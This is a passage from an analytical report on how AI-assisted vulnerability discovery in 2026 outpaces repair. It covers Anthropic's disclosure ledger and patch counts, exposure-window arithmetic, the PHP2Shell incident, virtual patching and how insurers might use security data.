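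Models appear to have improved faster at finding flaws than at repairing them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding flaws, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. Repairs are much harder to check, because one working attack proves that a flaw exists, while a repair has to block every attack of that kind and keep everything else working. Anthropic told 1Password that generating patches had outpaced verifying them. It recommended running the repaired program to check it and keeping experts as the final reviewers.

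### 217 fixes or 629

A dispute over Project Glasswing also concerns what counts as "fixed". VulnCheck counted 217 fixes among the 37,966 candidates that Anthropic had listed by 2 November, and called the result "a staggering failure". Anthropic's dashboard for the same day lists 629 fixes.

VulnCheck's figure is the number of entries marked "fixed" on Anthropic's ledger, a public list with one entry per finding. The dashboard's figure is the number of flaws "patched upstream", meaning in the original project. Anthropic includes a flaw in this figure once the maintainers have released a fix after receiving the report, whether or not they replied to it. Neither figure shows how many users have installed the fixes.

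Anthropic's glossary doesn't define "fixed", but the numbers strongly suggest that the ledger doesn't list every patched flaw as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks the ledger's valid entries down into 4,866 reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported and 217 fixed. The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, close to the dashboard's 5,087 reported flaws, so the two lists seem to cover the same reports. If so, about 412 of the 629 flaws that the dashboard counts as patched are still listed on the ledger only as reported. Cornelißen also reads the 217 as part of the 629.

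A likely explanation is that Anthropic marks a flaw "fixed" only when it reveals the details, which can be weeks after the patch. The ledger has been behind the dashboard from the start:

| Date in 2026 | Patched upstream, on the dashboard | "Fixed" on the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 97 | 27 |
| Early September | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 629 | 217 |

The better count of repairs is 629. VulnCheck's own research supports a higher number than 217, because it has found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish a CVE once they have a fix. Still, 629 is only 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported, so VulnCheck is right that repair lags far behind discovery. Some of those patches might have appeared without Anthropic, since in September Garrity found 18 flaws on the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

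### Anthropic's explanation

By the time of its May progress report, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and they had patched 75. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most of the flaw reports were still well within the 90 days maintainers have before publication. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches with Claude and probably misses some. Many maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

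The 90-day explanation was reasonable in May but is weaker now. Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 reports of all severities by 22 May, and the 90 days had run out for all of them by 20 August. In early September the dashboard showed 421 patches. Even if all 421 were for those reports, maintainers had patched only 26 percent of them. Some of the rest probably needed no patch, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the reports without checking them first, at the maintainers' request.

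Silent fixes could raise the total, but nobody knows by how much. The best-supported explanation for slow repair is overload. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes flaws that are still unpatched.

### How fast the backlog grows

A backlog grows by the number of new items minus the number that people finish. In the eight weeks from early September to 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 candidates, and the number of upstream patches rose from 421 to 629:

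11,813 candidates − 208 patches = 11,605 more candidates without a patch

That is nearly 1,500 new candidates a week against 26 patches. With VulnCheck's count of 15 new fixes, the difference would be 11,798.

This calculation exaggerates the problem, because many candidate flaws are false positives, duplicates or too minor to need a security fix. Maintainers also can't patch a flaw that nobody has told them about, and the largest queue is at Anthropic.

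A fairer comparison uses reports that maintainers have received. The ledger listed about 2,300 of these in early September and 5,083 in November, though Anthropic updates it in large batches, so the dates are rough:

2,785 reports − 208 patches = 2,577 more reports without a patch

Even this may overstate how many dangerous flaws remain unrepaired. If only one report in nine described a real vulnerability, as happened at curl, the new reports contained about 310 vulnerabilities, roughly 100 more than the number of patches. Most projects have probably had less scrutiny than curl, so the true figure should be higher. The backlog grew under each of these assumptions, but the estimated growth ranges from about 100 flaws to more than 11,000.

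By November, 4,458 reported findings had no known patch. Clearing them at 26 a week would take maintainers more than three years, even if Anthropic sent no new ones.

Reports sent before the end of 2026 have a 90-day deadline, which the latest of the 4,458 will reach around the end of January. Anthropic will then have to publish details of unpatched flaws or let its deadlines slip. It seems willing to let them slip, since in June Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found ten flaws that were past the 90 days and still private. Shorter deadlines for new reports from January will add to the pressure, although Anthropic's policy also promises to try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings.

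### Owners who repair their own code

Repair is much faster when the people who find a flaw also control the code. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had repaired in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. By comparison, Anthropic knew at the time of 97 patches across the 281 open-source projects it had reported flaws to.

Firefox is also open source, so the licence can't explain the difference. Mozilla has paid developers who know the browser well, a regular release schedule, and experience with this kind of work. In March 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

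Companies have had similar success with Claude Security, an Anthropic tool for scanning one's own code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, the user picks a repository, and Claude explains each finding and suggests a patch, which the company's developers review before any code is changed. In the three weeks after the launch, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

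That is about 700 a week, compared with 26 a week for Anthropic's open-source reports this autumn. Anthropic attributes the gap mainly to ownership, because a company can change its own code immediately, while an open-source fix usually depends on volunteers and a private disclosure process. However, the 2,100 come from an unknown number of companies, and Anthropic does not say how severe they were or how many flaws customers left open. Given the results of tests on AI patches, some of the repairs are probably incomplete.

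This is encouraging for QuiltWorks, since much of its repair work is supposed to be in code that clients own. A retailer with a good integrator should be able to repair its own website at closer to Mozilla's pace than a volunteer's, but CrowdStrike would need to publish the number of repairs to show that this is happening. The retailer still has to wait for maintainers to repair the open-source libraries its website uses.

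### OSS Scanner and the maintainers' workload

People couldn't check Anthropic's findings fast enough, so on 8 October the company launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unchecked reports to projects that sign up. curl's November reports came from this service.

KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) observes that this solves a problem for Anthropic, and that whether it helps maintainers depends on how much time they have. Maintainers now have to sort real flaws from false alarms themselves. In return, they hear about serious flaws sooner, which is valuable when attackers may find the same ones.

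The service is voluntary, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends it for projects that can already keep up with checked reports of serious flaws. The advice is sensible, but it means the service does little for the projects furthest behind.

Unchecked reports can also waste time by repeating the same bug. According to Poireault, Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. In November the dashboard showed 3,225, because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Some maintainers had evidently received the same bug from Anthropic more than once.

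Cornelißen runs KIberschutz, a much smaller project that also uses AI to look for flaws in open-source software. It checks every finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before contacting the maintainers. He writes that it has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and that 80 percent of them are now fixed. Anthropic's figure is 12 percent. The difference suggests that maintainers respond better to a few well-prepared reports, although Cornelißen is describing his own project, and its flaws may have been easier to fix or the maintainers less busy. KIberschutz can't easily expand, because its checking needs the same human time that Anthropic lacks.

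### Money and people for maintainers

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has also put $35 million into a Defender Advantage Fund for organisations that help maintainers secure their projects, after an earlier $4 million in direct support. It is also working with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, to help maintainers sort through bug reports.

The $35 million consists of credits for using Claude. TNW (2026) says the grants are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways that other projects can copy, and designing software that prevents whole classes of attack. Credits can pay for a model to draft and test patches, but they can't replace the wages a volunteer would lose by taking a day off work to review the results. New designs may be the best use of the credits, because a project that removes a whole class of flaws no longer has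 to review reports of them.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet supplies people as well as models. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the firm cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers and paired them with maintainers and models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects, filed 51 issues and submitted 64 pull requests (proposed code changes).

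This approach comes closest to what overloaded maintainers need, because an experienced engineer can discard false alarms and test a patch before a maintainer sees it. The maintainer still has to decide whether to accept the patch. According to flyingpenguin, the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, wrote their own fix instead of using one from Trail of Bits, and their fix contained a new flaw that let a visitor crash the server.

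## How fixes are installed before attackers strike

The hospital's remote-access gateway stays vulnerable until somebody at the hospital installs the maker's patch, even if the patch is perfect. Within hours of its release, attackers may have used the patch to find the flaw. The hosting firm Falcon Internet (2026) calls a published patch "effectively a map to the vulnerability". A release therefore protects the owners who install it but can leave everyone else at greater risk for a while.

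Even a careful hospital needs time to find every machine that runs the software, test the update, choose an hour when doctors can do without remote access, install the update and confirm that it worked.

### The exposure window in numbers

A system's exposure window ends when a fix or a block is in place on it. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each have one of these gateways, and that every ten days they patch half of those still open:

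share still open = 0.5^(days since the patch ÷ 10)

If attacks begin on day five, 0.5^0.5, or about 71 percent, of the gateways are still unpatched. If the hospitals work twice as fast, patching half of the remaining gateways every five days, the share falls to 50 percent.

Faster patching helps more than those two percentages indicate, because the gateways still unpatched on day five also get their patches sooner. The average time a gateway is open to attack equals the share still unpatched when attacks begin, multiplied by the halving time and divided by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). That average is 10.2 days at the slower pace and 3.6 days at the faster one, a reduction of about 65 percent.

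Speed helps less if attackers start before the patch exists, since nobody can install it any earlier.

| Attacks begin | Half patched every 10 days | Half patched every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days after the patch | 71% open, 10.2 days exposed on average | 50% open, 3.6 days exposed on average |
| 4 days before the patch | 100% open, 18.4 days exposed on average | 100% open, 11.2 days exposed on average |

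Real patching is usually less tidy than this, because some owners never install the update. A low average share of unpatched servers can also be misleading, because an intruder may need only one. If a hospital has ten vulnerable servers and each has a 6 percent chance of being unpatched after 40 days, there is nearly an even chance that at least one is still open to attack.

### How soon attackers arrive

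VulnCheck measures the time from the publication of a flaw's CVE record to the earliest evidence that attackers have used the flaw. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The report's more detailed counts give a different impression from the median, which suggests that attackers took a third less time.

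| Time from CVE publication to first known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day, or attacked before publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

Attackers had used 38 percent of the flaws within a month of publication in 2025, and 39 percent in 2026. The median fell mostly because very old flaws made up a smaller share of the list. The median is also a poor guide to how long a hospital can wait to install a fix, because attackers used many of these flaws almost immediately and many others only after years.

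The starting date is also approximate. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses the CVE publication date as a stand-in for the day defenders learn of a flaw. Garrity conceded to Infosecurity Magazine that the reality is more complex (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026). For example, a software maker may release a patch before the CVE record appears.

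These figures cover only flaws that attackers have exploited. In an analyst's note, *Can Frontier Virtual Patching Close the AI Exposure Gap?*, Montenegro (2026) writes that attackers can weaponise 29 percent of all CVEs within 24 hours. That would be about 14,000 flaws in 2025, but VulnCheck found only 884 newly exploited flaws that year. Montenegro probably mistook VulnCheck's 29 percent of exploited flaws for a share of all flaws.

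The evidence that attackers are speeding up is mixed. VulnCheck counted roughly 200 flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. But Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports that the number of newly disclosed flaws that scored 7 or more on CVSS and were confirmed to have been exploited rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. Rapid7 counts a narrower group, so both results could be right.

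Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measures the mean time from a patch's release to exploitation. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before the patch was released. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) concludes that this now happens routinely.

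However, a few extreme cases can greatly shift a mean. If attackers use four flaws 5, 10, 20 and 30 days after their patches, and a fifth 100 days before its patch, the mean is −7 days, even though owners had at least five days to patch four of the five. Mandiant's report also draws on its own investigations of targeted attacks (Google Cloud, 2026), which probably involve more skilled intruders than most companies face.

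Patching still helps even when attacks begin, on average, before a patch is released. In 2025, at least two groups attacked a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before a patch existed, and three more attacked it after the patches shipped. An owner who installed the patches promptly could have kept out those three.

### How long owners take

The best-known figures on installing fixes come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so it doesn't cover the period after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31 percent of breaches, and that this method overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the Verizon report's 19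 years.

Owners were also taking longer to install fixes. The blog Hive Security (2026) reports Verizon's finding that the median time to fully patch a known exploited flaw was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38 percent. With about three-quarters of the flaws not fully repaired, the 43-day median presumably covers only completed repairs, which would make the typical delay longer.

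Attackers had used 39 percent of VulnCheck's flaws within a month, before the median owner in Verizon's data had finished patching. The gap between Verizon's 43 days and VulnCheck's 80 therefore doesn't show that owners usually patch five weeks before attackers strike. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers blamed the rise in exploitation more on owners' growing difficulty in keeping up with patches than on attackers' use of AI, and they expected new AI models to make the problem worse.

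### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, tested how quickly website owners could patch. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, each had a severity score of 9.2 and let attackers run their own code on a web server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes one flaw in which a request that hit PHP's memory limit at exactly the wrong moment could leave behind half-prepared data, which PHP could later treat as valid.

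Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026) reports that the foundation had known about one of the flaws since 2024 but stalled for months. The foundation blamed a shortage of specialists and its habit of deciding by consensus, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (2026) adds that the bugs researchers found in 2024 didn't seem exploitable at the time.

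That changed when PHP joined OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme and the security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit. Barnes (2026) recounts in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that Calif soon asked Dusch, a security engineer working with the foundation, for an urgent meeting because it had a working exploit.

The foundation spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest web hosts. After identifiers for the flaws leaked, the project brought its public release forward to 21 October. Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the foundation accused Chainguard, a software security company, of breaking the embargo. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches.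 Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes many operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, looking for the right package and trying to tell whether the fix had installed. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that security companies sent out rules for detecting attacks while governments urged immediate patching.

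SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by the morning of 26 October a Dutch research laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 internet addresses. Of those addresses, 171 were sending code, not just probing. The researcher Adel Karimi confirmed 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, though Karimi had configured them to make the attack easier.

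There were still no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation. Unit 42 had linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim on 25 October because it couldn't confirm how the attackers got in.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The flaws were hard to exploit reliably, which probably prevented a lot of damage regardless of what the owners did. But Trail of Bits had built an exploit that its chief executive said worked on ordinary server configurations. The firm kept it private, but a capable attacker might have built another.

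The early fixes for large hosts probably helped as well. If hosts running 60 percent of the sites (an invented figure) had patched before the release, 40 percent would have been open to attack on the first day. If the remaining sites were then patched at the gateway owners' slower pace, 28 percent of all sites would still have been open on day five, compared with 71 percent without the head start. Whittaker credits coordinated disclosure with preventing many break-ins and says the embargo largely held. That seems fair for the months before the leak, but nobody can say how many attacks would have succeeded without it.

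On 19 November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, and one of those patches completed an earlier PHP2Shell fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a flaw that reopened the same attack route, possibly the flaw that prompted the second fix. An owner who patched in October but installed no later updates was vulnerable again.

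### Blocking an attack in the network

A virtual patch can end the exposure window without changing the vulnerable software. Suppose an attacker can take over the hospital's blood-test machine by sending it a patient name of more than 500 characters. A firewall in front of the machine can discard every message containing a name that long. The programming mistake remains, but an attack that has to pass through the firewall fails.

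Palo Alto Networks built its Frontier AI Critical Defense Program, launched in August 2026, around these blocks. Some of the flaw details come from the company's scanning system, NOVA. Others come from partners, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the manufacturer Mitsubishi Electric, the camera maker Axis Communications and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations exchange warnings.

According to *Frontier AI*, the programme's web page, partners share flaw details with Palo Alto Networks under embargo, and the company turns them into firewall rules for its customers. It then gives the manufacturers anonymised data on real attacks, which can help them decide what to repair first. Montenegro notes that the rules take effect without a restart or manual change, and that the company hides the sensitive details from attackers.

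Trend Micro, Fortinet and Broadcom have sold virtual patches for years. Montenegro says the new development is that Palo Alto Networks can build them for undisclosed flaws, sometimes before an official patch exists. Such early patches could have helped during the four days when attackers were ahead of PHP's patches.

The protection covers what the company calls "joint customers". An airport with Axis cameras benefits only if it has a Palo Alto Networks firewall in front of them, and with another company's firewall it has to wait for the official update. A manufacturer can reduce this unfairness by giving the same details to several firewall companies.

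A virtual patch can fail even on a network with one of these firewalls. An intruder who is already on the same part of the network as the blood-test machine might reach it without passing through the firewall. The firewall may also be unable to read encrypted messages. A narrow rule might stop the known attack but miss a variation, as many AI-written patches do, and a broad rule might block a genuine test request. Each additional partner also makes a leak more likely, as the PHP embargo showed.

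Montenegro worries most that owners will treat a virtual patch as a permanent repair and forget that the flaw is still there. The hospital should record an expiry date for every virtual patch and check before then whether it can install the actual fix.

The programme justifies this approach on its page by saying that AI has cut the time between discovery and exploitation "from days to hours". That may be true of some flaws, but VulnCheck's count of early attacks has stayed steady, which doesn't support the claim in general. The launch announcement also gives no figures on how many attacks the blocks have stopped. The case for virtual patches is strongest where owners can't install the official update quickly.

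### Equipment that can seldom be patched

Axis cameras and door controls are used at airports and government sites, where updates often require maintenance windows of days or weeks, according to Compare the Cloud's *Axis Communications joins Palo Alto Networks programme*. A door controller that fails during an update could lock staff out or leave a restricted area open. Davison (2026) reports in *Axis Communications joins Palo Alto Networks Program as founding partner* that Axis wants virtual patches to give customers time to test the official update before installing it.

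The problem is common. Palo Alto Networks surveyed 215 security decision-makers in Japan about obstacles to defending against frontier AI. TECH+'s *フロンティアAI対策に企業が苦慮、6割が「人材不足」「パッチ適用」に課題* (2026) reports that 61 percent named the operational constraints of patching and 32 percent named old systems or products that their makers no longer support. Palo Alto Networks sells a remedy for both problems, but the answers are plausible.

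Equipment that no longer gets updates is harder to protect than equipment that gets them slowly. If the maker of a hospital's blood-test machine has gone out of business, no official patch will ever come, so any temporary block on attacks has to stay in place for as long as the machine is used. The hospital can put the machine on its own small network and let it communicate only with the computer that needs its results. It should also start saving for a replacement.

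### Small firms and their providers

A dental practice has no one to read security notices, so its safety depends largely on the IT firm that looks after its computers. CrowdStrike relies on such firms to bring QuiltWorks to small businesses, Alspach reported.

A provider can install fixes much faster than its clients would on their own. Suppose it looks after 200 dental practices that use the same remote-access software. It can test the update once, install it at five practices that evening and reach the other 195 the next day. Without the provider, each of the 200 dentists would have to notice the warning and find time to install the update.

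A small shop whose website was with one of the large hosts may have had the PHP fix before its owner had heard of the flaw. But the October release covered only PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5, and Arghire reported that many servers ran outdated versions. A provider that had put off upgrading an old website had to move it to a newer version before installing the patch, which can break old code.

The assessment that begins a QuiltWorks engagement doesn't guarantee that fixes will be installed quickly either. A practice should ask its provider how many days it allows itself to install an urgent update, whether it works at weekends and who checks that every machine received the fix. It should have the answers written into the contract.

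### When to wait and test

A bad update can cause more harm than the flaw it repairs. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers. The hospital has to weigh the risk of a failed update to its gateway against the risk of leaving it exposed for a few more days.

Suppose installing the patch immediately carries a 2 percent chance of an outage costing $300,000, an expected cost of $6,000. Three days of testing would cut the chance to 0.5 percent and the expected cost to $1,500. Testing therefore saves an expected $4,500, as long as nobody breaks in during those three days.

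The hospital earlier put the chance of a break-in through this gateway at 18 percent a year, or about 0.05 percent a day, with a loss of $2 million:

3 days × 0.0005 × $2,000,000 = $3,000

On an ordinary day, the hospital should test first, because testing saves more than the extra exposure costs. If attackers start using the flaw and the daily chance rises to 0.5 percent, three days of waiting cost $30,000 and the hospital should install the patch at once. The break-even point is a daily chance of 0.075 percent, so a believable report of attacks is often enough to change the decision.

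The hospital can usually install the update on a spare gateway first, check for an hour that doctors can still log in, and then update the main one, keeping the old version ready in case something goes wrong. A virtual patch makes a longer test safer. A failed update to a machine that keeps a patient alive may do so much harm that the hospital should block the attack and wait for a planned shutdown to update the machine, even while attackers are using the flaw.

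## How insurers use the coalitions' security data

If the hospital has a cyber policy, its insurer may have to pay for the damage when a flaw is repaired too late. The insurer usually learns about the hospital's security only roughly once a year, when someone there fills in an application form. In *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, Woods (2023) recalls a practitioner who described these forms as an exercise in "how to lie the least".

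QuiltWorks could give insurers a running record of which flaws a client has and how quickly it repairs them. CrowdStrike has announced four functions for its insurance partners. All four depend on this kind of data, but CrowdStrike has described them only in outline.

### Insurers and brokers

An insurer loses money when intruders get into a client's systems, while brokers such as Lockton and Marsh keep their commission either way. Liberty Mutual, an insurer, has its own cyber underwriters, according to its *Where there’s risk, there’s Resolution™*.

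One of Coalition's companies is a broker that acts for several unrelated insurers, and another is a licensed insurer. Another company may therefore bear much of the loss on a policy that Coalition sells. Skadden's *Coalition Announces Global Cyber Insurance Partnership With Allianz* (2026) describes a large arrangement of this kind, in which the German insurer Allianz is moving its commercial cyber business to Coalition. Coalition will set the prices and manage the claims, while Allianz provides long-term insurance capacity, the money that backs the policies.

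An underwriter can use a scan's list of open flaws to raise the price or refuse cover, while a broker can use it to decide which insurers to approach and what the client should repair first. So a client might reasonably show its broker more than it shows its insurer.

### The four functions

The first function is financial risk modelling, which estimates how much a client could lose. At our hospital, the inputs might include the number of patient records, the cost of a day without the booking system, any unrepaired flaws, and what similar break-ins have cost other hospitals. The board could then decide how much cover to buy and how large a retention to accept.

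CrowdStrike promises boards "a precise measure" of their exposure, but it has published no model or sample report, and such precision seems unlikely. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) quotes an insurer that rebuilt its ransomware model after heavy losses in 2020 and admitted that the new one came from its own understanding, "not from real data". Insurers have even less claims history for attacks that use frontier AI.

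The second function is exposure ranking, which would use the insurers' claims records to help decide which flaws to repair first. CrowdStrike hasn't published how much weight those records get or given an example.

The insurer Resilience already runs a similar service. Hinton (2026), in *Marsh And Resilience Bundle Threat Hunting Into Asia Cyber Insurance*, reports that Resilience's analysts screen out about 95 percent of known vulnerabilities as low risk and warn clients about the rest. Clients have repaired 77 percent of the flaws in those warnings. Nearly a quarter of the flaws that Resilience considered truly exploitable therefore went unrepaired despite its warnings.

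CrowdStrike calls the third function "underwriting confidence", in which the insurer would base its underwriting on current information about a client's flaws and repairs. Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, said in MSSP Alert's *MSSPs see new opportunity as CrowdStrike extends QuiltWorks to cyber insurance* that insurers can't take on frontier AI risk blindly. *CrowdStrike expands QuiltWorks with cyber insurers* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes underwriters and clients working from a shared view of the client's exposure. The public material doesn't specify what an underwriter would see in that view, or how slow a client's repairs would have to be to affect the price of its insurance.

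Continuous data is also hard to use during a one-year policy. Woods points out that insurers can usually impose requirements only before the client signs. If a scan finds a dangerous flaw in the third month, the insurer can warn the client but generally has to wait until renewal to change the price. Coalition plans to continuously scan the clients it takes over from Allianz and use the results at renewal.

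The last function is to send claims data back to the people who find and repair flaws. If claims showed that remote-access gateways caused half of all hospital losses, CrowdStrike could rank gateway flaws higher. This function could become the most valuable of the four because it would connect particular repairs with actual losses.

It is also probably the hardest to set up. According to Woods, insurers treat claims data as a competitive advantage and won't share it with each other. In the United States they also tend to put lawyers in charge of investigating a break-in, so that people suing the client can't obtain the findings. This can distort the written record of how the intruders got in, the information CrowdStrike would need most. CrowdStrike hasn't published what the insurers have agreed to share. If each insurer sent its data only to CrowdStrike, CrowdStrike would have a fuller record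 of losses than any of them.

### No discount for joining

The May announcement included no premium discount, guaranteed cover or new policy for QuiltWorks clients, and none of the insurance partners appears to have published one since. Coalition, Lockton and Resilience contributed supportive statements to the announcement, but Liberty Mutual and Marsh did not.

The insurer Coalition offers the closest thing to a discount, a credit of up to 12.5 percent of the premium for clients who use Falcon Complete, a service in which CrowdStrike's staff watch for attacks and respond to them. A QuiltWorks assessment alone doesn't qualify a client for the credit. Clients can get the same credit with a competing SentinelOne service or with Coalition's own. Insurance-Canada.ca (2024) reported a premium credit for Coalition's service two years before QuiltWorks existed.

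Some partners have launched other products since May. In July, Coalition began offering large US businesses up to $25 million of cover, after expanding its partnership with Allianz (Coalition, 2026). In September, Marsh and Resilience launched Cyber Protect, which gives companies in Asia (except China) free access to Resilience's scanning if they buy cyber cover through Marsh. The benefit is modest, but clients can tell what they get and how to qualify.

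Some insurers' discounts for customers of security vendors are public. Sophos, another security vendor, advertises that users of its monitoring service get 33 percent off cover from Cysurance in Australia and 12 percent off from Cowbell in Britain. Perhaps the QuiltWorks partners haven't published discounts because they are negotiating them privately, or because they don't yet know how much the repairs reduce claims.

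### Who keeps the savings

Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance each year of a break-in that costs $5 million. Its expected loss is 0.02 × $5,000,000, or $100,000 a year. If a repair service cuts the chance to 1.5 percent, the expected loss falls to $75,000, saving the company $25,000 a year on average.

The company has a retention of $250,000 and enough insurance to cover the rest, so its insurer would pay $4.75 million after a break-in. If the premium stays the same, the insurer gets nearly all of the saving:

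insurer's saving = 0.005 × $4,750,000 = $23,750

client's saving = 0.005 × $250,000 = $1,250

If the service costs $20,000, buying it would benefit the client and insurer overall. But the client would pay $20,000 to save $1,250, so it would sensibly refuse unless its premium fell by more than $18,750. The insurer comes out ahead with any cut below $23,750. A cut of $21,000, for instance, would leave the client $2,250 and the insurer $2,750 better off. If the service cost $30,000, no discount could make both better off.

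Coalition's 12.5 percent credit looks generous by this arithmetic. If the premium is twice the expected claims, as in the manufacturer's policy, it is $190,000 and the credit is $23,750. That is all the insurer would save from a service that prevents a quarter of break-ins. Coalition may believe that Falcon Complete prevents more than a quarter, or that the companies that buy it are safer to begin with.

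An insurer has reason to hesitate over even a smaller discount, because the client could move to a competitor the next year, and the competitor would then benefit from the repairs. The insurer also can't easily check that the yearly break-in rate is 1.5 percent. Among 1,000 such clients, it would expect 15 break-ins a year instead of 20, but chance alone often changes the count by four or five.

The example leaves out losses that no policy covers. Woods and Moore argue in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* that a security measure benefits the client more than the insurer, because insurance covers only some of the harm. Suppose the same break-in would also cost the company $4 million in customers who leave and never return. The service would then be worth another $20,000 a year to the company. This would raise the company's own saving to $21,250, which is more than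 the service's full price of $20,000.

Real companies bear very different shares of their losses. Coalition's *Dispelling the Myth That ‘Cyber Insurance Doesn't Pay Claims’* cites claims data showing that large companies had an average retention of about $1.8 million, and insurance paid 27 percent of their incident costs. Small and midsize businesses had an average retention of about $41,000, and insurance paid 69 percent. If the $25,000 saving were split in those proportions, a large company would keep $18,250 and a smaller one $7,750. A few very large losses distort these averages, but large companies still have more reason to pay for repairs themselves, while a small business such as a dental practice is more likely to need a discount.

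### Earlier bundles of security and insurance

Insurers were selling combinations of security work and cover more than 25 years ago, although CrowdStrike calls QuiltWorks the "industry's first model" to combine finding and ranking flaws, expert repair, and financial protection. Woods and Wolff write that the American insurer AIG took 25 percent off the premium if the National Computer Security Association had audited and certified a client's security. The broker InsureTrust sent auditors to test clients' networks and advise on rebuilding them. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best-performing companies spent up to 30 cents of every premium dollar on making clients safer. Insurers replaced this work with cheaper automated checks as they began selling to smaller firms.

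In 2018 Cisco also announced a cyber insurance offer with Apple, the broker Aon and Allianz, which it described as an industry first. Aon assessed the client's security and recommended improvements. Apple (2018) said that clients using Cisco's ransomware protection or qualifying Apple devices could get better terms from Allianz, in some cases with a lower retention (the part of a loss the client pays itself) or none. According to Anderson Kill, clients might also be able to count the cost of some security products towards the retention after an attack.

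Google Cloud's 2021 programme with Allianz and Munich Re was closer still to what QuiltWorks promises underwriters. A Google tool examined a client's cloud security and produced a report, which the client could send to the insurers. Allianz Commercial (2021) said both insurers would use the reports to assess risk and simplify the application. Coverager's *Google Cloud, Allianz and Munich Re team up for cyber insurance* reported that the partners called the programme "first-of-its-kind" and linked the price of cover directly to the client's security. Woods and Wolff note that it was initially open only to US companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion.

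Some insurers monitor their clients' systems without partnering with a security vendor. The cyber insurer Coalition continuously scans the internet-facing parts of a client's network and warns the client about new weaknesses. At-Bay, another cyber insurer, does much the same. This September the insurer Mosaic launched HALO, an underwriting system that keeps running after the client has bought a policy. Hinton (2026), in *A Carrier Built The Thing Vendors Have Been Selling*, counts at least six other proposals since March to build continuous monitoring into underwriting.

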